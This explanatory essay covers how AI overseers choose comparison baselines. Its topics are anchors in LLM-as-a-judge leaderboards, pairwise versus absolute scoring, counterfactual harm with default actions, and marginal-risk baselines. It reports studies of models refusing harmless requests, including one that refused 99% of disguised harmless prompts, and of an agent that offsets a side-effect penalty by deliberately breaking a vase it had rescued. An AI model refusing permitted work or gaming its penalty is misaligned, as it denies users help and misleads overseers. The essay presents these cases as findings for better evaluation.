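Many judges favor the response shown first, or the one shown second, so careful evaluators run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the last two figures.

Two popular benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, save money by having the judge compare each model only with a reference model, called the anchor. They rank the models by how well each does against the anchor, so the judge never directly compares most of the pairs in the ranking.

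### Circular preferences

Those claims rely on transitivity. If the judge prefers model A to the anchor and the anchor to model B, it should also prefer A to B.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a judge's three pairwise preferences among a trio of models are inconsistent on AlpacaEval prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, they were inconsistent on 21% to 23%, whichever models were compared.

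Sensitivity to the order of the responses explains part of this inconsistency. Swapping the responses changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference in at least one comparison on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even on prompts where the order made no difference.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles between models when they averaged over all the prompts, but the rankings still changed with the anchor. When they used each of 20 models as the anchor in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. This is a strict test, because if two adjacent models swap places in just one ranking, both fail.

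Violation rates vary a good deal among other judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found violations in 15.2% of small groups of responses judged by Llama-3.1-70B. Most of these involved ties, where the judge called A equal to B and B equal to C but still preferred one of A and C over the other. This isn't clearly a mistake, because differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

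An average can also hide which documents have the most cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) compared eight systems' summaries of 30 documents and found that, depending on the judge, 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. Such percentages can arise even when cycles are rare, because eight systems form 56 trios per document. If 1% of trios were cyclic at random, about 43% of documents would contain a cycle. On the worst document, however, nearly a third of the trios were cyclic, and an overseer would want to identify that document.

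*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports cycles in at most 1.7% of trios, after excluding every trio in which a verdict depended on the order of the options. This exclusion probably removes many of the close calls, where cycles are most likely.

### A consistent judge with two rankings

A ranking can depend on the anchor even if the judge never contradicts itself. Suppose two models each answer ten sensitive but legitimate questions, including which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One model is cautious and gives a partial answer every time, which the judge considers worth 6 out of 10. The other is erratic and gives four full answers worth 9 each and six refusals worth 3 each.

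| Opponent | Cautious model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong anchor (every answer worth 8) | wins 0 of 10 | wins 4 of 10 |
| Weak anchor (every answer worth 5) | wins 10 of 10 | wins 4 of 10 |
| Each other | wins 6 of 10 | wins 4 of 10 |

The judge prefers the answer worth more, so its preferences are transitive on every question. But the erratic model ranks first against the strong anchor, while the cautious model ranks first against the weak one. This is because comparison with the strong anchor measures how often a model is excellent, and comparison with the weak one measures how often it is adequate. Here the strong anchor would badly mislead an overseer worried about needless refusals.

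Xu and colleagues attribute the changes in their rankings to circular preferences. That may be partly right, but this effect could instead have caused some of the changes, and a more consistent judge wouldn't remove it.

### Twenty-two anchors

The largest test of anchors is *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, by Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026). They used 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, which comprise 500 difficult questions about subjects such as software and mathematics and 250 creative writing tasks. Five judges, all models with downloadable weights, compared every pair of models on every prompt, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers could then treat each model in turn as the only anchor and see how far the resulting ranking departed from the ranking based on all pairs.

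They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. They also compared each ranking with one based on human votes on the website Chatbot Arena.

The figures below are from the researchers' summary table for the five judges.

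| Judge | All pairs, agreement with humans | Best and worst anchor, agreement with all pairs | Best and worst anchor, agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.983, 0.844 | 0.562, 0.371 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.957, 0.766 | 0.581, 0.371 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.974, 0.784 | 0.505, 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.965, 0.818 | 0.505, 0.276 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.957, 0.827 | 0.410, 0.229 |

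Agreement with the all-pairs ranking differs by 0.13 to 0.19 between the best and worst anchors, and agreement with the human ranking differs by 0.18 to 0.31.

The researchers' separate tables for each judge, which list every anchor, don't quite match this summary. In the detailed table for DeepSeek-V3, the main judge, the best anchor scores 0.957 and the worst 0.818 against all pairs. The gap is the same as in the summary, but both scores are lower. Against the human ranking, the gap is 0.257 in the detailed table and 0.191 in the summary. The general finding holds in both.

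Ranking 22 models means ordering 231 pairs. According to the detailed table, when DeepSeek-V3 is the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the anchor reverses about 5 of these pairs relative to the all-pairs ranking, while using OpenAI's o3 reverses about 21. The strongest model in the set, o3, was the worst anchor for all five judges. Very weak models also tended to make poor anchors, and models in the middle did best. In a smaller replication on AlpacaEval with 11 models, the worst anchor was a weak model, Falcon 40B, which scored 0.600. AlpacaEval normally uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo as its anchor, and the preview version of that model scored only 0.782, compared with 0.964 for the best two anchors.

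Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. Replacing the worst judge with the best raises the all-pairs ranking's agreement with humans by 0.181, from 0.333 to 0.514. The comparison slightly exaggerates the anchor's relative importance, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. But much of the gap between judges comes from Qwen3 8B, which the researchers included as a small, cheap option, and without it the gap is 0.095.

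Most anchors did little harm. In the detailed table for DeepSeek-V3, the average anchor's agreement with the human ranking was 0.480, almost as high as the 0.495 from comparing all pairs, which takes about ten times as many comparisons. The danger is that developers, rather than picking anchors at random, often pick the strongest model they have because it seems a natural standard.

### Informative comparisons

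On about 500 of the 750 prompts, no model beat the anchor, o3. If every model loses to the anchor on a prompt, that prompt provides little information about which model is better.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure this with an anchor's informativeness, the share of comparisons in which two models get different verdicts against it:

*I* = (pairs of models with different verdicts, added up over all prompts) / (*N* × *M*(*M* − 1)/2)

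Suppose four models are each compared with the anchor on one prompt, which gives six pairs of models. If all four lose clearly, no pair has different verdicts, so the informativeness is 0. If two win and two lose, the verdicts differ in four of the six pairs, so the informativeness is 67%. With many models and only wins and losses, the maximum informativeness is about 50%, reached when half of the models beat the anchor.

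The judges in this study could also declare ties and distinguish slight wins from clear ones, so higher values were possible. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness ranged from 45.5% for o3 to 61.1% for o3 Mini, a mid-performing model in this group. Differences in informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well the anchors reproduced the all-pairs ranking.

The 250 prompts on which some model beat o3 can't account for all of o3's 45.5%, so part of it must come from differences of degree, such as between a slight loss and a clear one. A leaderboard that counts only wins, ties and losses discards some of that information, so even o3's figure overstates what such a leaderboard can use.

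Low informativeness also means that a benchmark needs more prompts. Suppose a developer wants to show that one model is better than another, and that on prompts where their verdicts differ, the better model comes out ahead 55% of the time. The standard approximation for the number of informative prompts is

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

where *p* is 0.55. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The top of the fraction comes to 1.241 and the bottom is 0.05, so *n* is about 617.

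Those 617 prompts are only the informative ones, so at 45% informativeness, roughly that of o3, the developer needs 617 / 0.45, or about 1,372 prompts in all. At 61%, roughly that of o3 Mini, the total is 1,012. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750 prompts, too few to reliably detect the difference with either anchor. By the same formula, 750 prompts are enough to detect a win rate of about 57% with o3 as the anchor and 56% with o3 Mini. A better anchor therefore helps only a little, and developers who want to separate close competitors need more prompts or direct comparisons.

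Another option is a statistical test that takes the size of each win into account. In the researchers' simulations, this reduced the number of prompts needed at average informativeness from 1,143 to 930, which is still too many for the benchmark.

o3 may have another problem as an anchor besides wasted prompts. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts, the average anchor's agreement with humans matched that of the all-pairs ranking at around 600 prompts, but agreement for the o3-based ranking stayed well below. We'd expect this if comparisons with a very strong anchor also measure something slightly different, as in the example of the cautious and erratic models. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

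### Choosing an anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an anchor where possible. Some evaluations have a natural anchor. For example, developers who want to know how a new training method compares with similar existing ones should use the newly trained model as the anchor and draw no conclusions about the other pairs. With up to three models and no natural anchor, they should compare all pairs, which requires no more comparisons than judging each model against an outside anchor. With four or more, they should consider whether they need a full ranking, since comparing a few pairs of interest is often enough.

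Evaluators who do need a ranking should avoid using the strongest and weakest models as anchors, test the proposed anchor on a small sample, and report its informativeness with the results. The test needs little data. With only ten prompts and at least eight models, estimated informativeness correlated above 0.91 with the figures from the full benchmark.

An anchor is middling only relative to the models in the comparison. A developer who tests five of the best current models against an anchor from the middle of last year's leaderboard may find that all five beat it nearly every time, which is the reverse of the o3 problem. The anchor therefore has to change as models improve, but changing it makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. The rule of choosing a middling anchor also assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive on average, and it is meant to reproduce the all-pairs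 ranking, which agreed only moderately with human votes.

Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed anchor with a tournament. After a correction for length, comparing all pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry model raised Kendall's τ with the human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863. To save money, they also tried matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, as Swiss-system chess tournaments do. The rankings were nearly as good, and a new model on a leaderboard of 20 needs about 5 opponents instead of 19.

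### Pairwise comparison or absolute scores

Developers could avoid choosing an anchor by having the judge score each response alone, but these scores often conflict with the judge's pairwise verdicts. Wang and colleagues found such conflicts in 23.3% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B. They count it as a conflict when two responses get the same score and the judge then prefers one of them, so some of the disagreement reflects only the coarseness of a five-point scale.

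The main argument for absolute scores is that superficial features influence them less. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content. The rewritten response won in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in 9% of cases when the judge scored the responses separately.

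They also gave judges pairs in which both responses followed all the formatting instructions, which was the only thing the judges were supposed to assess. The judges' scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but when the same judges compared the responses directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties. Presumably, judges comparing two equally good responses look for a difference and find one in the style.

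Scores that are nearly always tied will be hard to sway, but they could also miss real differences. Tripathi and colleagues partly address this worry by testing pairs in which one response broke some of the instructions. Pairwise comparison and scoring both usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply if that response had broken only one or two instructions, while scoring accuracy hardly changed. However, formatting rules are unusually easy to check, and scores may be less dependable for vaguer qualities.

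A further experiment shows the alternative's influence directly. Judges ranked responses A and B together with a third response, which the researchers then replaced with a different one. The replacement reversed the order of A and B in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the judge and the third response's position in the list.

Landesberg (2026) argues for pairwise comparison in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. A GPT-5 judge scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 59.8% of pairs were tied. When the judge compared the same responses directly, 3.9% were tied. If choosing at random counts as 0% and always choosing the better response as 100%, absolute scores achieved 21.1% of the possible gain and pairwise comparison achieved 61.2%. But some of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which made the task easier,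 and pairwise judging didn't always help when there were four responses to choose from.

These results are compatible. Tripathi and colleagues' tied pairs were equal by design, so declaring a tie was correct. In many of Landesberg's tied pairs, one response really was better according to the reference ratings, and the judge usually picked that response when forced to choose. Pairwise comparison makes the judge more sensitive to all differences, including irrelevant ones.

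Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found the same trade-off within one study. They tested judges on ordinary pairs of responses and on adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows how often, in percent, the judges agreed with people.

| Judge | Ordinary: scores | Ordinary: pairwise | Adversarial: scores | Adversarial: pairwise |
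|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

On adversarial pairs, pairwise judging is less accurate than scoring by 16 points for the weakest judge and 2 for the strongest. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts that the researchers read, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but chose it anyway. When GPT-4o mini analyzed each response separately before comparing them, its accuracy on adversarial pairs rose to 78.1%, the same as with scores, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 67.2% to 64.1%.

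Newer judges may be less swayed by length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, and found almost no correlation between pairwise verdicts and differences in length (below 0.011 for every judge). It used ordinary responses, however, so it doesn't show how judges would treat a bad answer that was padded on purpose. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did pad the rejected responses, and found that a small Qwen3 judge's verdicts were 73.9% consistent when it answered immediately and 83.5% when it reasoned first. The order of the responses can also still affect verdicts. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the response in a given position almost exactly half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 percentage points away from an even split.

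Absolute scores can also hide a bias. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, one judge gave louder and quieter versions of a recording the same score but chose the louder one 59% of the time in direct comparison. The scores were too coarse to show the preference, so an overseer who relied on them would have concluded that loudness didn't matter to this judge.

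## Default actions in judgements of harm and refusal

Saying that a response harmed someone usually means that it left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The word "otherwise" can hide which alternative is meant, just as a why-question can hide its foil. A needless refusal may leave a user no worse off than if they had never asked, but worse off than if the model had answered.

The most widely accepted definition in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account of harm. It holds that an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula. They argue that "without it" need not mean that nobody does anything. Their harm query therefore takes a default action as an input, along with a causal model of the situation and a measure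 of how good each outcome is for the person (its utility). If an action led to outcome *y*, the harm is

*h* = Σ *P*(*y**) × max(0, *U*(*y**) − *U*(*y*))

where *U* is utility, *y** is an outcome the default action might have produced, and *P*(*y**) is its probability given everything that actually happened. The max leaves out cases in which the default would have been worse. Those count toward the benefit, which has the same formula with the subtraction reversed.

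Richens and colleagues consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are equal, but the harms differ when the default is no treatment.

| | Lives, but would have died untreated | Dies, but would have lived untreated | Difference |
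|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 30 points |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

A doctor who cares about doing no harm would choose treatment 1. But treatment 1 is harmless only relative to no treatment. If the default is treatment 2, then treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because a fifth die under it and four fifths of those would have survived under the other. (This assumes, as the researchers' model does, that the allergy is unrelated to how patients respond otherwise.)

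### Failing to benefit

If we judged harm by comparing every action with its opposite, too much would count as harm. For example, if Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, this comparison implies that she harmed him, because he would have enjoyed them. Most people would say she only failed to benefit him. Philosophers call this the omission problem.

Richens and colleagues solve this problem by making "Alice keeps the clubs" the default action. Alice did keep them, so the harm is zero. If she worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

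Richens and colleagues hold that no single default suits every case. To find out whether a drug is harmful, people usually compare it with no treatment or a placebo. When a doctor neglects to give the standard treatment and the patient dies, the natural comparison is the standard treatment. When a passer-by with no duty of care fails to help, the natural comparison is doing nothing, though failing to help may still be wrong. Richens and colleagues compare this with medical trials, where a treatment's effect is always relative to some other treatment and the definition of an effect doesn't specify which one.

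The choice also matters for AI assistants. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An assistant that leaves the investment alone does no harm if that is the default. If the default is to cancel and return the $80, leaving it alone harms her whenever the return falls below $80, which happens about 42% of the time.

### A default utility instead

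Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, which is a level of well-being rather than an action. In their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and choosing the action over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. Their example is a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default utility plausibly includes the tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, not tipping does no harm.

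The default-action and default-utility accounts disagree about a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a standard drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But the obvious default action is to follow the guidelines, and an action can't do harm relative to itself, so the default-action account finds no harm. The default-utility account does find harm, because the patient ends up far below any reasonable default.

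Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline for comparison and needn't be the normal or right thing to do. Someone asking whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug, which gives the expected answer. They also object to the other side's numerical measure of harm, which compares an action with the best one available. By that measure, treatment 1 is harmful because treatment 2 would have saved some of the patients who died.

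The reply seems correct but limited, and the doctor's case is still a useful warning. A company that treats the response its own policy prescribes as the default will never find that following the policy harmed anyone. Choosing a default utility also requires judgment, and Beckers and colleagues say they have no general method for doing so.

People can also disagree about which actions were possible. In another case from the same paper, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car and mildly injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer had given the system only one other option, doing nothing, which would have injured him severely. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If a severe injury is worth 0, a mild one 0.5 and no injury 1, hitting the fence benefits Bob by 0.5 relative to doing nothing and, if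 he is right about his driving, harms him by 0.5 relative to the alert.

### One question and three defaults

Suppose a user asks a model whether a cold remedy is safe with their blood-pressure tablets. The outcome is worth 5 to the user if the model answers, 3 if it refuses, and 6 if it refers them to a pharmacist who can check their records. The harm is the value of the default action's outcome minus the value of the actual outcome, or zero if the difference is negative.

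| What the model did | Default: answer | Default: refuse | Default: refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered (5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refused (3) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Referred (6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering does no harm relative to refusal and 1 unit of harm relative to referral. Refusing does 2 units of harm relative to answering. An overseer who thinks of refusal as doing nothing will use the middle column, where no response does any harm, and so will treat the model like Alice with her golf clubs. If the user pays for a service that promises information about medicines, the model is more like the clerk in the shop, and the first column is more appropriate.

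With a default utility of 4, refusing is harmful and answering isn't. If the default utility is 5.5, answering is harmful too, because a referral would have been better.

These figures cover only the user, and other people may have more at stake. Suppose a user wants help writing a scathing review of a local plumber. The user's outcome is again worth 5 with an answer and 3 with a refusal, while the plumber's is worth 5 with an answer and 6 with a refusal. The totals are 10 for answering and 9 for refusing, so answering appears harmless. Measuring the two outcomes separately shows that, compared with refusing, answering benefits the user by 2 and harms the plumber by 1.

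The difference matters to anyone who thinks avoiding harm is more important than providing benefits. Richens and colleagues express this view by subtracting λ*h* from the utility, where λ is the extra weight on harm. With λ = 2, answering comes to 10 − 2 = 8 if the overseer counts the plumber's loss separately, less than the 9 for refusing. Their formula covers only one person, so it doesn't settle whether to add people's outcomes before or after measuring harm. Adding them first would be hard to defend when the user gains by injuring somebody else.

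A judgement of harm also depends on whose opinion of the outcome counts. Beckers and colleagues usually use the affected person's own preferences, but they mention that when a parent denies a child ice cream, the parent's view may be the relevant one. Developers make a similar choice when they refuse requests for the user's own good. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that an overseer can't determine from behavior alone how harmful an AI system believes its decisions to be, even if the system predicts their effects correctly.

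### Baselines for side effects

Researchers have also needed a default when training AI agents to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

*r* − β × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

Here *r* is the task reward, *s* the current state of the world, *s*′ the baseline state, *d* a measure of the distance between the two states, and β the weight on the penalty. The experiments tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

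The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works when the agent is the only thing changing the world. In one test, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi, so the agent takes it off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline and keeps incurring the penalty. The agent collects its reward, then puts the vase back on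 the belt to break. This behavior, called offsetting, occurred only with versions of the penalty that counted the rescue itself as a deviation.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent skipped only its latest action. The agent incurs the penalty for the rescue only once, so it has no reason to undo the rescue. On its own, this baseline misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later, doing nothing at that later step wouldn't have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing further, and compare the results. With this correction, the stepwise baseline passed both the sushi and the vase tests.

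Using inaction as the baseline can fail when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because the crash would have spilled it too. A better default would be to keep following the road, but that is hard to define for tasks in general. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that the baseline represents what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor effective, but leaves open how to choose a baseline.

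The same problem arises for language models if we treat refusal as doing nothing. Suppose a user has already mixed bleach with another cleaner, feels short of breath and asks what to do. A refusal could leave them in serious danger. A careless answer that leaves them in equal danger does no harm relative to the refusal, just as the spilled coffee does no harm relative to the crash. But both replies are harmful relative to telling the user to get into fresh air and call for help.

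Long conversations can hide delayed effects too. A model might explain one innocuous step of a dangerous procedure in each reply, and no single reply would do much more harm than a refusal at that point. An overseer would have to consider where the conversation could lead.

### Harmless requests as a control

Some safety tests score a model only on how many harmful requests it refuses, so a model that refuses everything gets a top score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much such a score can miss in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They studied tests that disguise harmful requests to see whether a model still refuses them, and added harmless requests on similar themes, disguised in the same way. They gave each of four small open models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

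| Model | Refused harmful, disguised | Refused harmless, disguised | Gap, disguised | Gap, undisguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 99% | 0 points | 82 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 30% | 61 points | 81 points |
| Tülu-3-8B | 93% | 48% | 45 points | 79 points |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 63% | 28 points | 37 points |

On the harmful requests, the models differ by only 8 points, and Llama looks safest. On the harmless requests, they differ by 69 points, and Llama refused nearly everything. When the requests weren't disguised, Llama could tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as any other model.

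A score based only on harmful requests can also fail to show an improvement. When Zhang and colleagues tested one family of models at successive stages of training, the refusal rate for disguised harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, but the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests grew from 20 to 46 points.

These results don't show that refusing disguised text is wrong. Few legitimate users send it, and the researchers take no position on this. Llama's gap was 18 points with a different disguise, so the complete loss doesn't occur with every disguise. The models are also small by current standards.

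An overseer needs to see a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, as well as the gap between them. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has the same gap as one that refuses all harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, but the first helps with too many harmful requests and the second refuses too many harmless ones.

### From refusing or complying to judging the output

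Refusal rates treat refusing and complying as the only options. OpenAI's safety training used to do much the same. The model was supposed to refuse any request that sought advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled one that did. In 2025 the company switched from judging the user's request to judging the effect of the response. According to Yuan and colleagues, the test is now whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action."

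The training examples show three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. For instance, someone who asks how car thieves work can get an overview of well-known methods. A user who says they intend to hurt people still gets a refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. The overseer now compares a flat refusal with the most helpful reply the policy permits, which is often something between a full answer and silence.

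Human reviewers compared replies to 2,000 real prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the pair of models meant to differ only in safety training, they found the new model more helpful 53% of the time and the old one 30%, with ties making up the rest. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the old one's. In the production pair, an automated grader rated the potential harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies to questions related to biological weapons, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

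OpenAI's automated measure of helpfulness also has a default. It scores replies from 1 to 4 and gives a flat refusal 1, the score for a reply of no value. This is reasonable if the alternative is a good partial answer, but less so if a short refusal is all the user needs, and models that always say something more will tend to score higher. The reviewers' preferences are better evidence because the reviewers didn't use that scale.

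*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. It keeps the model's decision to refuse and steers the wording toward explanations and constructive suggestions.

Zheng and colleagues studied 480 people and found that they liked partial compliance best of the four alternatives to a full answer. They also found that nine language models used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal, and that reward models often gave it the lowest score. Training on those rewards would push models away from the kind of refusal users like best.

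How well a reply matched participants' expectations explained more of the variation in their ratings than whether they had been assigned an innocent or malicious motive. This is a bit like judging the reply against a default level of utility set by the user's expectations. If so, the same partial answer might be more disappointing to people who are used to full ones.

The study measured only how users in the United States felt about replies written in advance. It did not survey the people whom a malicious user might hurt. User satisfaction is good evidence of the downside of a refusal for the user, but it can't show that a partial answer is safe.

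### What the user could do without the model

Whether a response makes harm materially easier depends on how difficult the harm would be without it. Developers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk with a model minus the risk under some baseline, such as what a person could do with a search engine and a library.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate the risk that a language model adds. Researchers break a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps. They use historical frequencies, case studies and expert opinion to estimate the probabilities and other quantities involved when attackers have no language model, then estimate how those figures change when attackers can use one.

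The case for judging a model by marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, is much the same as the case for comparing harm with a default. Refusing to repeat a warning printed on every bottle of bleach would protect almost nobody. Without a baseline, an overseer would blame the model for accidents and crimes that would have happened anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends limits on marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but says they should be set as an absolute increase rather than a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

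But the baseline can include other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline (for example, only the technology of 2023) from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they mean.

Suppose the yearly chance of some kind of attack is 1% without AI, each new model adds 0.1 percentage points, and companies have agreed not to release a model that adds more than 0.2. With a post-AI baseline, which includes the risk added by earlier models, every model passes, and after ten models the chance has doubled to 2%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this gradual, unnoticed rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. With a pre-AI baseline, the third model would fail because the total increase would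 be 0.3 points.

Philosophers call a version of this the preemption problem. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the simple account implausibly implies that Alice did him no harm. Richens and colleagues deal with this by holding Eve's actual behavior fixed. She didn't steal the clubs, so they ask how Bob would have fared if nobody had. Two companies whose models would give a criminal the same help could each make a similar argument, that the criminal would have got it from the other. Holding the other model's actual behavior fixed would mean asking what the criminal could have done with no help from either.

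A post-AI baseline is still useful to a company deciding about one release. In the example, blocking the third model would prevent only 0.1 points of risk, because the first two would still be available. But the same reasoning lets each company excuse its own recklessness by predicting that its competitors will be reckless, a danger that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also raises. The danger is greater for models with downloadable weights, because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers but can't recall copies that people have downloaded. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns especially against judging a new open model by comparison with the company's previous one.

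Reporting both figures would take developers little extra work once they had made the estimates, and it would show how much a small marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline. The choice hardly arises for some dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control, because there is no level of risk without AI to subtract.

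## How to choose alternatives systematically

An overseer who wants to choose comparison alternatives by rule rather than by habit can follow six steps:

1. State the decision that the comparison will inform, and derive the alternative from it.
2. List the candidate alternatives before seeing any results.
3. Change one property at a time, or cross two properties that usually occur together.
4. Check that the system could realistically produce each alternative.
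5. Repeat the comparison with several alternatives and report how far the conclusion moves.
6. Confirm the result on cases that played no part in choosing the alternatives.

The steps come from philosophy, statistics and several branches of machine learning, and each has its own evidence. The running example, with invented results, is the refusal to say which household cleaners are dangerous to mix.

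### Starting from the decision

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to retrain the model to answer the question about cleaners, and what the new training examples should cover. To decide whether to retrain, the developer needs to compare the refusal with the reply that retraining would teach, a full answer that tells the user what not to combine and why. To choose the examples, the developer also needs to compare the question with other prompts to find out what in it triggers the refusal. The curt refusal that made the original reply look considerate is irrelevant to both decisions because nobody is proposing to make the model curter.

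*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this step into a formula for choosing which pairs of responses to label. An error in a learned reward matters only if it changes which responses the model gives, so the formula favors comparisons that reduce such errors.

Stating the decision takes little more than a conversation, but the result applies only to that decision. A team that later worries about rudeness will have to add the curt refusal it left out as an alternative.

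### Listing candidates in advance

Overseers who have already seen the results may be tempted to keep only the alternatives that gave a clear result. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that test builders first list the phenomena the test should cover, such as counting or the order of events, and then edit the test items slightly so that the right answer changes. For example, a sentence that correctly describes a picture of two dogs becomes false if "dogs" becomes "cats" or "two" becomes "three." An item's edited versions form its contrast set. The researchers advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits, because the edits would then be skewed toward that model's quirks.

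They made contrast sets for ten existing tests, and the models they tried did worse on all ten sets than on the original tests. Accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On a reading test that involves arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and the model got every item right in only 39% of the sets. People scored about the same on the original and edited film reviews (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edits had not simply made that task harder. On another test, people's scores fell by 6.8 points, so the models' scores may have dropped there partly because the questions were harder. The models are far behind current ones, but the results show how much an ordinary test can miss.

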